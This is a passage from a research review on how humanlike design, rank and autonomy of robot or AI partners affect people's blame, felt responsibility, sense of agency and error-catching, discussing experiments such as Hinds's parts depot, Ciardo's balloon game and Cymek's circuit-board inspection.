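Experiments that swap a human for a machine have produced mixed results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Stuart and Kneer's participants mostly blamed the robot less than the human. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whichever agent violated a norm, and that the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

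That last pattern suggests that an AI partner could be a scapegoat. Nyilasy and colleagues found the reverse in four experiments, which are the most substantial evidence against the idea that people receive less blame when they work with AI. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that handled loan applications and made a mistake. The second member was either a colleague or "an Artificial Intelligence system", and the story didn't indicate which member had erred. Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the person being judged and 50 was an even split.

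| Experiment | Participants | Person judged | The team's mistake | With AI partner | With human partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 in all | An employee | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | Loans too big for clients to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
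| 4 | 601 in all | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | | "Jo" | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

(For the falsified finances, the paper's overview gives a mean of 65.6 and a gap of 14.2. The 64.6 in its results section fits the reported overall effect of 12.15 points better.)

The gap appears in every row, for both trivial and serious mistakes. It appears even when people judge themselves, which is surprising because they could have blamed the machine and the story gave them no reason to think they had done anything wrong. They still judged themselves less harshly than Jo, by about nine points in the AI team. In the first experiment, people with an AI partner took slightly less than half of the responsibility, though more than they took with a human colleague.

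In the second experiment, the AI's perceived lack of autonomy accounted for 5.33 of the 12.15 points, less than half. The third experiment ruled out another explanation, that people take the blame because AI threatens their sense of worth. In the fourth, people rated the AI as having much less of a mind than a human colleague (about 3.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

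The questionnaire's design may partly explain the contrast between autonomy and mind. Participants rated autonomy on sliders between the same two parties, just after rating responsibility that way, and those who had moved the responsibility sliders towards the human may well have moved the autonomy sliders the same way. Participants rated mind on an ordinary scale and for the partner only. The researchers measured autonomy without manipulating it and did not preregister the experiments. I trust the gap itself, which appeared four times, more than the explanation for it.

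The larger limitation for studying humanlike design is that the AI system never had a name, a face or a job title, so the gap is not evidence of what those features do. The two members were also partners in the story, whereas an operator's job is to check the machine's work.

### From a reader's verdict to an operator's work

These verdicts, like the ratings people gave after the simulated drone crash, come too late to affect anyone's checking. People who tend to blame the machine afterwards might also check carelessly beforehand, or they might only form that opinion after the loss.

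It isn't clear how the prospect of blame would affect the manager who approves Heath Ledger's packets. If she expects colleagues to hold her responsible for the AI's mistakes, as the bank experiments suggest they would, she has a reason to check more. But she may never think about blame, or complacency may outweigh it. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated responsibility, not behavior such as reporting an error. The first-person versions of their story come closest to an operator's position, but those participants only imagined working at the bank and had no loan files to open or errors to catch.

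## Experiments with people working beside a robot or software partner

A few experiments gave people actual work to do with a machine, which puts them closer to the manager's position than a story about a bank does. In most of these, the person and the machine worked as a team, and the question afterwards was who was responsible for the result. None gave the person the job of approving the machine's output. In two, though, the machine gave advice that the person could follow or ignore, like Heath Ledger's recommendations to approve or reject a payment.

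### One robot with two coverings

The first direct test, by Hinds and colleagues, is still the clearest. In it, 292 students each worked for about 20 minutes in a mock parts depot with a partner called Chip, either a man or a robot on wheels. The student read items from a list, and Chip said which cabinet and drawer held them and carried the bins on a tray.

The researchers used one commercial robot and changed only its covering. The humanlike version had a face, ears, hair, arms and legs, and wore a denim shirt and a baseball cap. The machinelike version was metallic and angular, with a silver box for a body. A man in the next room steered the robot and spoke for it in both versions, and he also played the human partner. Written instructions told the students that their partner was their subordinate, peer or supervisor. The three partners and three ranks made nine groups of 32 or 33 people.

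This design isolates the effect of looks unusually well, because the name, the voice and the script stayed the same. But it can't show the effect of a name or a voice, since even the silver box was called Chip and talked like a man. The difference in looks was also modest. In a pilot study, 94 people in a public plaza rated the humanlike robot 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness and the machinelike one 2.90.

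After the task, the students received a made-up scoresheet that gave their four bins marks between 72% and 100%. They then answered five questions about responsibility, each on a scale from 1 to 7:

- How far was it their job to perform well?
- How far did they feel ownership of the task?
- How far was their performance out of their hands? (Hinds and colleagues reversed this score.)
- How far did good performance rely on them?
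- How far did they feel obliged to perform well?

The averages of the five answers were as follows.

| Partner | As subordinate | As peer | As supervisor | All ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Humanlike robot | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.64 |
| Machinelike robot | 5.24 | 4.92 | 4.88 | 5.02 |

Students who worked beside the humanlike robot felt less responsible than those who worked beside the machinelike one. The difference was 0.38 points (95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.67), which corresponds to a correlation of −0.18. The interval excludes zero, but the effect is small. If you picked one student at random from each group, the student with the machinelike robot would feel more responsible about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

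The five questions are about the student's own performance, which limits what the result can show about oversight. A student could feel fully responsible for filling the bins but not at all responsible for noticing that Chip had sent her to the wrong drawer. An operator's job is mostly to notice errors like that. Students who feel one kind of responsibility probably tend to feel the other, but the experiment didn't test this.

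Students gave the humanlike robot more credit than the machinelike one for what had gone well (4.50 against 4.13) but blamed it about as much for errors (3.39 against 3.30, p = 0.63). Some later papers misreport this result. For instance, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiment as showing that people blamed the humanlike robot more. Across the whole sample, felt responsibility and blame were only weakly correlated (−0.15), so it would be unsafe to infer one from the other.

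Hinds and colleagues built five problems into the task to test whether students handed over more of the work to the humanlike robot. In one, the list called for twelve bright green connectors but the drawer held eleven. Students were relying on the robot if they asked it whether a dark green one would do instead of deciding alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, reliance averaged 4.60 with the humanlike robot and 4.42 with the machinelike one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Nearly everyone consulted the robot nearly every time, so there was little room for appearance to matter. Testing whether people miss more of a humanlike machine's errors would require a task with errors to find.

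The researchers expected people to feel more kinship with the humanlike robot, and they counted words such as "we" and "our" in the videotapes as a sign of this. Students used slightly fewer of these words with the humanlike robot. They talked more overall with the machinelike robot, perhaps because they thought they had to explain more to it, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. The experiment therefore found the predicted drop in responsibility, but no evidence of the greater kinship that was expected to cause it.

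### The man and the two robots

The man scored 4.81 and the two robots averaged 4.83, but one robot scored above him and the other below. The similar scores therefore don't show that working with a robot feels like working with a person.

The overall averages gave little support to the idea that people treat humanlike machines as they treat people, but the table's results for subordinate partners support it better. People with a subordinate partner felt almost as responsible working with the man (4.65) as with the humanlike robot (4.62), and clearly more responsible with the machinelike robot (5.24). The gap between the man and the machinelike robot was 0.59 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.0. This pattern is what you would expect if a face and a shirt led people to share the job with a junior robot as they would with a junior colleague. The subordinate results are also the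 closest to the payments case, since the manager ranks above her agent.

The supervisors' column doesn't fit this pattern, because people felt most responsible beside the man (4.95) and least responsible beside the humanlike robot (4.60). Perhaps people feel answerable to a human boss but not to a robot with the title of supervisor. But each group had only about 32 students, so the gap of 0.35 may be noise. The subordinates' column calls for the same caution, since it is easier to single out after seeing the numbers than before. Hinds and colleagues did predict that the machinelike subordinate would produce the highest score, and it did (p = 0.01 against all the other robot groups), but they made no such prediction about the man.

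The students were in effect talking to the hidden operator, so even the machinelike robot conversed far better than any real robot of 2004. That probably made the two robots more alike and the measured effect smaller. When the researchers asked how the robot worked, 42 students (21.5% of those who had worked with one) suspected that it was not autonomous, but leaving them out did not change the pattern. A language model could now hold this conversation without a hidden operator, so the set-up is more realistic today than it was in 2004.

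The students are a bigger worry. Their average age was 20 and a half, the researchers paid them regardless of how well they did, and none of them stood to lose a job or $36,000. They rated their motivation at about 7 on a ten-point scale. The effect might be smaller at work, where an employee who expects to answer for a mistake might feel just as responsible beside either robot. Hinds and colleagues expected the opposite, that higher stakes and more humanlike robots would strengthen the effect. The depot experiment can't show which prediction is right. Its 20 minutes were also too short for the novelty of a robot to wear off or for trust in it to build up.

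### A robot that acts on its own

The partner's behaviour may matter more than its appearance. Drawing on observations of a delivery robot in a hospital, Kim and Hinds (*Who Should I Blame?*, 2006) ran an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its actions. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less of both to themselves and the other participants. According to Kawai and colleagues, this happened even though the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

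This matches the written scenarios, in which people blamed machines more when the machines had more autonomy. Here, people also blamed themselves less. But the result is about what a robot does, not its face or name.

When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot less. This may be because people had suspected one another of causing behaviour they didn't understand. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was autonomous, which is when its behaviour would have been hardest to understand.

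Kawai and colleagues measured perceived mind and responsibility in the same people, which few of these experiments have done. They analysed data from 48 Japanese adults in their twenties. Each played a money game against three opponents: a woman in another room, a small robot called Sota and a computer. In each round, both players chose to ask for more or give way. If only one asked for more, that player won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither won anything.

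To make sure the players would be disappointed, the researchers falsely told them that earlier players had averaged 500 yen. They also had every partner ask for more in six of the ten rounds, in random order. A player who asked for more every time would have ended up with 340 yen. The players then rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible they and their partner were for the shortfall.

| Partner | Partner's responsibility | Own responsibility |
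|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3.42 | 4.17 |
| Robot | 3.02 | 4.33 |
| Computer | 3.10 | 3.88 |

The comparison between the robot and the computer comes closest to testing design here. The robot had a body, greeted the player and moved its neck, while the computer was silent and had a webcam on top. The researchers described both as using artificial intelligence to read the player's face. Players took slightly more responsibility when they had lost out against the robot than against the computer, the reverse of what Hinds and colleagues found, but the differences between partners were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.51).

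Players who thought the robot better at planning, remembering and thinking tended to hold it less responsible relative to themselves (correlation −0.43), while those who thought it more capable of feelings tended to hold it more responsible (0.34). The first result seems to contradict mind perception theory, which links the ability to plan with deserving punishment. Kawai and colleagues point out that the theory's evidence comes from cases in which everyone knows who caused the harm. In their game, nobody could tell whose choices had caused the poor result, so a player who thought the robot clever might conclude that the mistake was their own.

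It can be just as unclear who is at fault for an overpaid invoice. If the manager thinks Heath Ledger is very good at matching, she may assume that she misread something. She would still feel responsible, but she would have no more reason to open the purchase order next time.

The direction of cause is uncertain, though. The players gave these ratings of the robot's mind after they had lost out, and ratings from before the game did not reliably predict whom they held responsible. A player who was annoyed with the robot might have rated it as less intelligent, in which case blame would be shaping perceptions of the robot's mind, not the reverse. Neither correlation appeared with the computer. The game also made the partner a rival for money, unlike a manager's invoice software.

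### What rank adds to appearance

A firm that gives an agent a job title usually places it below someone, and in the parts-depot experiment, rank affected blame more clearly than appearance did. Students blamed robot supervisors for errors much more (3.83) than robot peers (3.07) or robot subordinates (3.13), and they also gave the supervisors less credit. Hinds and colleagues suspect that the students resented a superior who showed no particular skill, since the robot only named drawers and carried a tray.

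In the same experiment, the robot's rank had little effect on how responsible people felt. Averaged over the two robots, felt responsibility was 4.94 with a subordinate, 4.80 with a peer and 4.74 with a supervisor, differences well within chance. Lei and Rau (2021), in *Effect of relative status on responsibility attributions in human–robot collaboration*, did find an effect of rank. They had 54 students choose product posters together with Nao, a small humanoid robot introduced as a supervisor, a peer or a subordinate. The higher the robot's rank, the less responsible students felt and the more they attributed the outcome to the robot. This effect was strongest among students who thought that people should defer to those above them.

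Nao looked the same in every group, so Lei and Rau's result reflects only the effect of rank. It is encouraging for oversight, because an operator normally outranks the machine. In the depot, however, calling the robot a subordinate seemed to increase felt responsibility only when it looked like a machine. The gap between the machinelike and the humanlike robot was 0.62 points for subordinates, 0.24 for peers and 0.28 for supervisors. The groups of 32 were too small to show whether a humanlike appearance removes the added sense of responsibility that comes with being in charge, or whether the gap is the same size at every rank.

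Gall and Stanton varied rank and appearance together in a task that looks more like supervision. Their 31 participants (average age 35) guided aircraft on a screen to a landing strip while avoiding collisions and a danger zone. An AI teammate recommended routes, and the participant could accept each recommendation, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft by hand. Each participant played 24 short rounds with six teammates, all of which had rates of 10% for false alarms and 10% for misses.

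Three of the teammates were drawings of men in army shirts, who greeted the participant in a synthetic English-accented Australian voice. The other three were drawings of machines, and they were silent. One, two or three stars marked a teammate's rank, and the participant always had two. After each round, participants rated how far the teammate was to blame for errors, using the two blame questions from the depot experiment. Averaged over the four kinds of round, the ratings out of 7 were:

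| Teammate | One star (subordinate) | Two stars (peer) | Three stars (superior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 2.93 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
| Machinelike | 3.22 | 3.01 | 3.19 |

Participants blamed humanlike teammates more when they had a higher rank, but did not do this for machinelike ones, as would be expected if a human appearance leads people to apply human rules about bosses and juniors. Averaged over ranks, appearance made almost no difference to blame. Participants blamed the humanlike subordinate less than the machinelike one mainly in hard rounds, where the difference was 0.73 points (95% interval from 0.25 to 1.22).

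The odds of participants accepting a recommendation were also about a third lower from machinelike teammates than from humanlike ones, and about one and a half times as high from subordinates as from superiors. The effect of rank held for both humanlike and machinelike teammates. Overall, participants accepted only about a fifth of the recommendations and ignored, rejected or overrode the rest.

If these results are right, managers will follow an agent's advice more and blame it less when their firm presents it as a humanlike junior. Blaming the agent less doesn't necessarily mean that people hold themselves more responsible. Gall and Stanton conclude that people accept more of the blame themselves, but they never asked participants about their own share. Someone can also blame a teammate less because he thinks the round was hard or the score was acceptable.

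There are other reasons for caution. After every round, participants rated whether the teammate had been a leader or a follower, and their answers were nearly identical for all three ranks, between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7. Some had noticed the stars, since one wrote of having to take the lead "due to my ranking", but most did not seem to feel outranked or in command. The analysis of trust covers 8,195 decisions made by 31 people, but its list of predictors has no term for the individual, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published figures. The depot experiment's result also conflicts on the main point, because students there blamed a machinelike supervisor (3.72) more than a machinelike subordinate (3.18) too.

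### Who takes the failure

Self-serving attribution is the habit of taking credit for successes and blaming failures on someone or something else. If people also blame machines in this way, those who had just done badly may have rated their own responsibility too low.

People working with machines only sometimes take credit for success and blame their partner for failure. In Lei and Rau's experiment, students claimed the credit for success whether the robot was their supervisor, peer or subordinate. They blamed a supervisor robot for failure, but accepted the blame themselves when the robot was a peer or subordinate. Kawai and colleagues' players all did badly, and on average they held themselves more responsible than any of their partners. Kawai and colleagues warn that this may be partly cultural, because Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures.

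Results for software without a body were similarly mixed. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app that they described as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers told the students that they had come either 1st or 68th out of 74, a result chosen at random. Losers reported feeling less in control than winners, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and losing did not reliably change how far students thought the app had acted deliberately. Students who described themselves as less sociable saw less intention in the app after losing than after winning, so they were probably not blaming it. With 31 people and one question each about the student and the app, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

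So an operator who ranks above the machine doesn't seem especially prone to shift blame onto it, which makes the low ratings in the depot a little more likely to be honest. This may change when the machine is designed to accept blame. *Who is responsible?* (2025) found that people prefer robots that blame themselves after a mistake to robots that blame the person or the team. A firm that wants a likeable agent therefore has a reason to make it apologise, regardless of how this affects the manager's sense that she was responsible for catching the mistake.

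*Diffusion of Responsibility in Human-Robot Teams*, by Brauckhoff and Kunold, describes an experiment on whether a robot's appearance affects how responsible people feel for a team's failure. Participants imagined applying for a job in a team with Pepper, a humanoid robot that introduced itself on video either with or without its head. Each participant then did a test with the robot, which either calculated invoice amounts or recognised emotions in faces. Everyone received a poor team score regardless of performance, and rated their feeling of control and each party's credit and blame. The researchers expected people to feel less responsible for the failure if the robot had its head.

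Brauckhoff and Kunold ran this experiment online, but their published report describes the design without giving results. The best evidence on whether a human appearance shifts the blame for a poor result is still the parts depot experiment. It found no such shift, though the lowest mark any student received was 72%.

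## Measurements of how much control people feel

The robot experiments mostly asked people about responsibility after the task was over. Psychologists who study the sense of agency, or felt control, usually take a measurement after every round, so each person answers dozens of times. This lets them detect much smaller changes, but the tasks have to be short and simple, and most consist of pressing a key at the right moment.

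### Rating control and timing an action

Researchers measure the feeling of control directly by asking people to rate it with a number after each round, using a question like "How much control did you feel over the outcome?"

The indirect measure is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported in 2002. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap between them. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they pressed the key deliberately than when something else moved their finger. Some researchers ask for the estimate in milliseconds, while others ask participants to hold down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last, or to report where a clock hand stood when they pressed the key.

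Binding is attractive as a measure because people don't know what their time estimates are for. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that people giving ratings can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, which makes ratings easier to slant than time estimates.

A feeling of control is also only loosely related to moral responsibility. The manager approving Heath Ledger's packets could feel little control over a payment and still consider herself responsible for it, or feel complete control over something no one would blame her for, such as which packet to open first.

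Binding reflects responsibility even less directly. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which one person led and another followed in setting off tones. The followers reported less responsibility for the tones than the leaders did, but the two showed similar binding. Binding can also change with the outcome. In *It's Not My Fault*, it was weaker when the action led to a loss of money, possibly because people were distancing themselves from a bad result.

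Some researchers doubt that binding measures agency at all. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* reports that a growing body of work suggests binding depends on seeing one event cause another, whether or not anyone intended it. In one virtual-reality experiment, people showed binding while they passively watched a copy of their own arm press a button. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the older experiments with involuntary movements had flawed methods, and that where intention did affect binding, the effect was rather small.

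Binding also requires an action, and many oversight failures are failures to act. The manager could judge when her click on "approve" took effect, but leaving the purchase order unopened has no effect that she could time.

### The balloon, the robot and the pump

In the best-known experiments on how much control people feel beside a robot, Ciardo and colleagues had people play a balloon game and rate their sense of control. Each player started with 2,500 points and watched a balloon on a screen inflate towards a pin. Players could stop the balloon by tapping a cube, but they then lost between 1 and 60 points, with smaller losses the longer they had waited. If the balloon burst, they lost 80 to 100 points.

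The player was alone in half of the rounds. In the others, Cozmo, a small toy robot on tracks, became active, drove to its own cube and could also stop the balloon. If it did, the player lost no points. The researchers programmed Cozmo to stop the balloon in 60% of these rounds, and only when the balloon was 90% of the way through inflating. After every round, players rated on a scale from 1 to 8 how much control they had over the number of points lost.

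In a second experiment, a pump that sometimes broke down replaced the robot. A breakdown saved the player's points just as Cozmo's tap had. In a third experiment, people played with Cozmo on one day and with a human, whose face they couldn't see, on another. The control ratings below come only from rounds in which the player stopped the balloon.

| Possible helper | People analysed | Control without helper | Control with helper | Bursts without helper | Bursts with helper |
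|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozmo | 30 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| Faulty pump | 30 | 5.82 | 5.72 | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Cozmo (third experiment) | 26 | 6.58 (both helpers together) | 6.28 (both helpers together) | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Human (third experiment) | the same 26 | | | 8.3% | 8.1% |

Cozmo's presence lowered ratings by 0.27 points in the first experiment. The drop was fairly consistent from person to person (p = 0.002) but small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 1.64. Ratings fell by 0.30 in the third experiment, with no reliable difference between the robot and the human.

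Ciardo and colleagues conclude that players felt less control because they saw Cozmo as having intentions, which they would not attribute to a broken pump. This fits Beyer's interference model. But the pump comparison is limited evidence for it, because the two groups differed in other ways. Thirty other people played with the pump, they pressed a space bar instead of tapping a cube, and their ratings were about 0.6 points lower throughout. Ciardo and colleagues suspect that hearing about a faulty pump made this group distrust the whole set-up, so that they stopped the balloons earlier and lost more points.

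A significant drop in one experiment and a non-significant drop in another do not show that the two drops differ. After adjusting for points lost, the estimated drop was 0.29 with Cozmo and 0.09 with the pump. The published figures imply a p-value of at least about 0.11 for the difference between these drops, so it could well be due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, the robot and the pump differed in more than perceived intention. Cozmo moved around, and the players saw its name in a high-score table. The researchers had also told them that it was trying to improve its score, which comes close to telling them that it had a goal.

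A simpler explanation is that players with a helper really did have less control, because less depended on them. Fewer balloons burst when Cozmo was there to catch the late ones. The pump provided the same safety net without a reliable fall in ratings, which is evidence against this explanation, but only as strong as the pump comparison itself. The burst rate alone does not explain the ratings well, because it hardly changed in the third experiment and ratings still fell. In the first experiment, players who stopped the balloon themselves also lost slightly fewer points beside Cozmo (9.46 against 10.14), which should have made them feel more in control.

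The number of balloons that burst matters more for judging whether the drop in felt control is bad. In the first experiment, players stopped 79% of the balloons when alone and about 55% when the robot Cozmo could help, partly because Cozmo stopped some first. Fewer balloons burst with Cozmo's help than when players were alone. Players felt slightly less in control while the results improved, so a lower rating is not by itself a sign of worse oversight.

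A burst balloon is the closest thing in this game to a missed invoice, and Cozmo's presence made no reliable difference to ratings on rounds when the balloon burst. There were fewer of these rounds, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the measured drop in ratings came from rounds in which people had just done their job successfully.

None of the three experiments varied how humanlike the robot looked, and Ciardo and colleagues leave that to future work. The third experiment included a questionnaire on how players saw Cozmo, and those who found it more humanlike, lively or intelligent did not report less control. This result is compatible with a threshold beyond which a more humanlike partner makes little further difference.

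### A humanlike body and a game beforehand

In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* (Sahaï and colleagues, 2023), 28 people shared a reaction-time task with another human, a bare servomotor or a humanoid robot, and estimated the delays between actions and their effects. Binding, the tendency to perceive these delays as shorter than they are, is used as an indirect measure of felt control. It was much weaker with the servomotor than with the human. It was stronger with the humanoid than with the servomotor, both for people's own actions and for their partner's.

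This is the most direct test of appearance among the agency experiments. People's sense of agency was stronger with the humanlike robot than with the plain motor, at least on the indirect measure, which is some evidence against the worry that human features weaken it. However, the robot and the motor also differed in size and movement, and Woolford and Suzuki cite other studies in which giving an artificial partner humanlike movement or traits did not significantly change binding.

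Psychologists speak of a "vicarious" sense of agency when people show binding for somebody else's action. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, tested for it with iCub, a humanoid robot. People watched a clock hand and reported where it stood when they pressed a key or, in other blocks, when iCub pressed one. In half of the blocks, a tone followed a quarter of a second after the press. People showed binding if the tone shifted the reported time of the press towards it.

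Of the 34 people tested, 31 provided usable data, and they showed binding for the robot's presses as well as their own. The published estimates work out at about 19 milliseconds for people's own presses and 11 for iCub's. Roselli and colleagues call the two comparable, but the difference only just missed significance, so that may overstate the similarity. People who were more inclined to attribute intentions to robots showed stronger binding for iCub's presses (p = 0.03). The experiment had no machinelike robot for comparison, so it can't show whether iCub's human shape affected these results.

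In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues at the University of East Anglia varied how people got to know a robot but kept its body the same. Their 112 participants first spent about five minutes playing a game with the robot, Cozmo, in which they slid a cube towards it and tried to snatch the cube away before Cozmo could tap it. For half of the players, Cozmo seemed to act by itself and looked cheerful or disappointed after each turn. The other half could see the experimenter steering it. Everyone then estimated the time between a key press and a tone when they, the experimenter or Cozmo pressed the key, and the time between two tones played by the computer.

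People who played the social game showed binding for Cozmo's key presses, while the mechanical group's time estimates were no different for Cozmo than for the computer's tones. The social group also rated Cozmo as having more of a mind (4.32 against 2.31 on a nine-point scale) and were more willing to call its parts a face or hands. So a short friendly game can have the effect that a humanlike body might have. However, the experimenter stayed in view, steering the robot, while the mechanical group made their estimates. This gave that group an obvious person to see as the cause, which may have mattered more than the earlier game.

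These results don't show that getting to know an agent socially would help oversight by making a manager feel that its actions are partly her own. In the same experiment, people showed as much binding when they watched the experimenter press the key as when they pressed it themselves, and presumably none of them thought they had pressed the experimenter's key. Binding for a watched action may show that people connect the press with the tone, but not that they feel answerable for either. The social game also made no reliable difference to binding for people's own key presses, which are the actions an operator most clearly has to answer for.

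### When the two measures disagree

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) took both measurements in the same people. They moved the balloon game online and replaced the balloon with a growing circle. The partner, "Bobby", was a program that appeared as a smiling emoji and could stop the circle in some rounds. Players rated their control on a 100-point scale and reproduced the time between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour. A reproduction score of 1 means an exact match, and lower scores mean stronger binding.

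| Condition | Control, first experiment (123 people) | Control, second experiment (102 people) | Gap score, first experiment | Gap score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watches | not tested | 69.7 | not tested | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People said they had less control when they had a partner who could act, yet their binding became stronger. The fall in ratings is well supported, but the evidence for the change in binding is weaker. That change was statistically significant in both experiments, but the combined data were only about three times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not. In the first experiment, the shift amounts to remembering an 800-millisecond gap as roughly 55 milliseconds shorter.

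A partner who only watched did not reliably change either measure. Players also acted about as often when Bobby, an emoji in the corner of the screen, was watching as when they played alone (83% of rounds in both cases). As with Cozmo, a tendency to see human qualities in machines was unrelated to the results, with correlations of −0.04 for ratings and 0.05 for binding.

Le and colleagues attribute the stronger binding to choice. A player who is alone has to act or lose the most points, but one playing with Bobby can hold back and hope that Bobby acts. Acting is then more of a decision, and earlier work has linked having more options to stronger binding. Le and colleagues explain the lower ratings with Beyer's model. The choice explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the binding results and had made no prediction about binding beforehand.

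Another pair of experiments produced the opposite split. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studied people who give an order and leave the computer to carry it out, which is closer to what the manager does when she clicks "approve". In the second experiment, a player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved that way to win or lose 10 points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others she pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

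The 47 people analysed showed binding between their key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. When asked who had caused the movement, they mostly said that they had if they had chosen it, and mostly that they hadn't if the computer had. These answers were sensible, but the time estimates didn't reflect the distinction. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on instinct to make people take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions, and should prompt them to reflect. The experiment also suggests that people feel more responsible when they give the computer a specific instruction. A manager who has to enter the amount she is approving might feel more responsible for it than one who presses a general "approve" button, though the participants were moving a ghost for points, which is very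 different from paying a supplier.

Binding and ratings cannot substitute for each other. A researcher who used only binding in the Bobby game could report that an artificial partner strengthens people's sense of agency, while one who used only ratings could report that it weakens it. In the ghost game, the two researchers would disagree about whether people felt they had caused the result of their own instructions.

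People's reported sense of agency and their binding may be hardest to reconcile when the partner is a machine. In an experiment by Woolford and Suzuki, people steered a cursor to a virtual button alone, jointly with another person or jointly with a computer. Binding did not differ reliably between the three conditions. People who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed stronger binding when they shared control with another person, but there was no such relationship when they shared it with the computer.

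Ratings of control are more useful than binding for studying oversight, because they are considered judgements, as is felt responsibility. Binding concerns gaps of 0.2 to 1.5 seconds between an action and its result, whereas the firm might discover its $36,000 overpayment weeks after the manager's click. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), on household robots, used a questionnaire and noted recent doubts about whether the indirect measures predict outcomes for users.

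Ratings also have problems. Le and colleagues included rounds in which the circle stopped by itself and players could only watch. In the first experiment, players still rated their control over those rounds at 32 out of 100. Ratings can also depend on what people are told. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a computer partner in which participants reported agency when the researchers told them that they had caused the outcome. And a low rating may be accurate, since a manager does have less control over matching when software does it. Researchers who want to know about responsibility have to ask about it separately, as researchers did in the drone oversight experiment.

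Brain recordings might eventually measure attention more directly. An exploratory analysis in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (2026) suggested that people may disengage earlier from a joint action with a robot than from one with a human. But the analysis compared a robot with a person, so it doesn't show how robots with more or fewer human features would differ.

Either measure would be useful as evidence about oversight if feeling less control were linked to doing less. Le and colleagues looked for a similar link. In their first experiment, players acted in 82% of rounds when alone and 68% when Bobby could help, though Bobby's own stops account for some of the difference. How often a player acted did not reliably predict how much control they reported or how strong their binding was.

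## Do people check less when the machine is humanlike?

People's sense of control is at best an indirect measure of their oversight. To learn whether humanlike design weakens oversight, researchers have to measure checking directly, by recording where people look, how many errors they catch, or how quickly they step in.

Many experiments measure trust instead. Trust is an attitude and checking is a behaviour, and one can change without the other.

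### Missing errors beside a machine without a face

Any effect of a name or a face comes on top of the lapses people already make with ordinary automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explained two of these lapses, automation complacency and automation bias, as failures of attention, though researchers had usually studied them separately. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not fix it.

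People can also check information without taking it in. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people using an automated aid looked up the information that would have exposed an error, but still missed the error and had no idea what the information had been. In another study, most pilots looked at the display showing which mode the aircraft's automation was in, but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

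Cymek and colleagues found something similar in their own experiment, in which 42 students spent about 90 minutes searching 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The researchers blurred each image except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so they could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

One group worked alone, while the other double-checked boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected. This second group saw red marks where the robot had "found" defects. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the task, then missed five of the 24 in the last quarter.

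Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (missing 15%), while students working after the robot found 3.30 (missing 34%). The published p-value of 0.029 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because that figure fits a test for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. But Cymek and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance.

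Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and spent similar amounts of time searching. The formal comparisons cover only the first three quarters of the task, before the robot missed anything. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

So the students working after the robot caught fewer errors without reporting that they felt less responsible. This suggests that people can miss more errors for reasons other than feeling less responsible. It doesn't rule out a small drop in how responsible the students felt, since the researchers asked 42 people a single question about it, after the task.

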